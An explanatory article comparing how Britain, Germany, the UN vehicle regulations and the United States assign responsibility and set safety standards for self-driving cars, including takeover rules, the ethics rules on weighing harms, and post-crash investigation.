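Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle responsibility before anyone dies. Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company that answers for how it drives. While the car drives itself, a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but must take over when it issues a valid takeover request. A journey with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Companies commit a crime if they withhold or misstate safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result.

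The Act also requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making British roads safer overall. Under that standard, a car would have to slow down for a possible hidden child whenever such a driver would, whatever probability its software had calculated. The detailed requirements depend on the principles and on secondary legislation. The government planned small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

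Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. It considered licensing justified only if the systems were expected to do less harm than human drivers. The rules allow cars to be programmed with a general policy of reducing the number of injuries in an unavoidable accident, but not to select between people by age, sex or other personal features. Those who create the risk also may not sacrifice people who had no part in it.

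These rules restrict the penalties a planner assigns to harms more than the probabilities it estimates. A car may slow down for a pedestrian it estimates to be a child, because children are more likely to run out, but it may not use that estimate to value the child's life above or below an adult's. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes this ban on weighing personal features. It also requires a human technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off remotely, which are the kind of slow interventions that remote staff can realistically make.

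UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays available. The car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, and it must keep driving safely in the meantime. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer by itself. The regulation therefore doesn't rely on a person to take over within a second or two to prevent a crash.

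The regulation's guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver for judging what was preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Like Waymo's model, it measures the reaction to a visible hazard better than the caution that should come before it. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It would require manufacturers to monitor the cars in use and to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

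The UN regulation does not bind the United States. Under federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and no standard sets a general test of how well an automated system must drive. FMVSS 127 will require automatic emergency braking, but it does not cover decisions such as how fast to pass a school. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate a system and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety.

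The federal government therefore tends to examine a system's estimates after something has gone wrong, as it is doing in Santa Monica. In 2019 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. States decide whether the cars may operate and who is ticketed for traffic violations. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.
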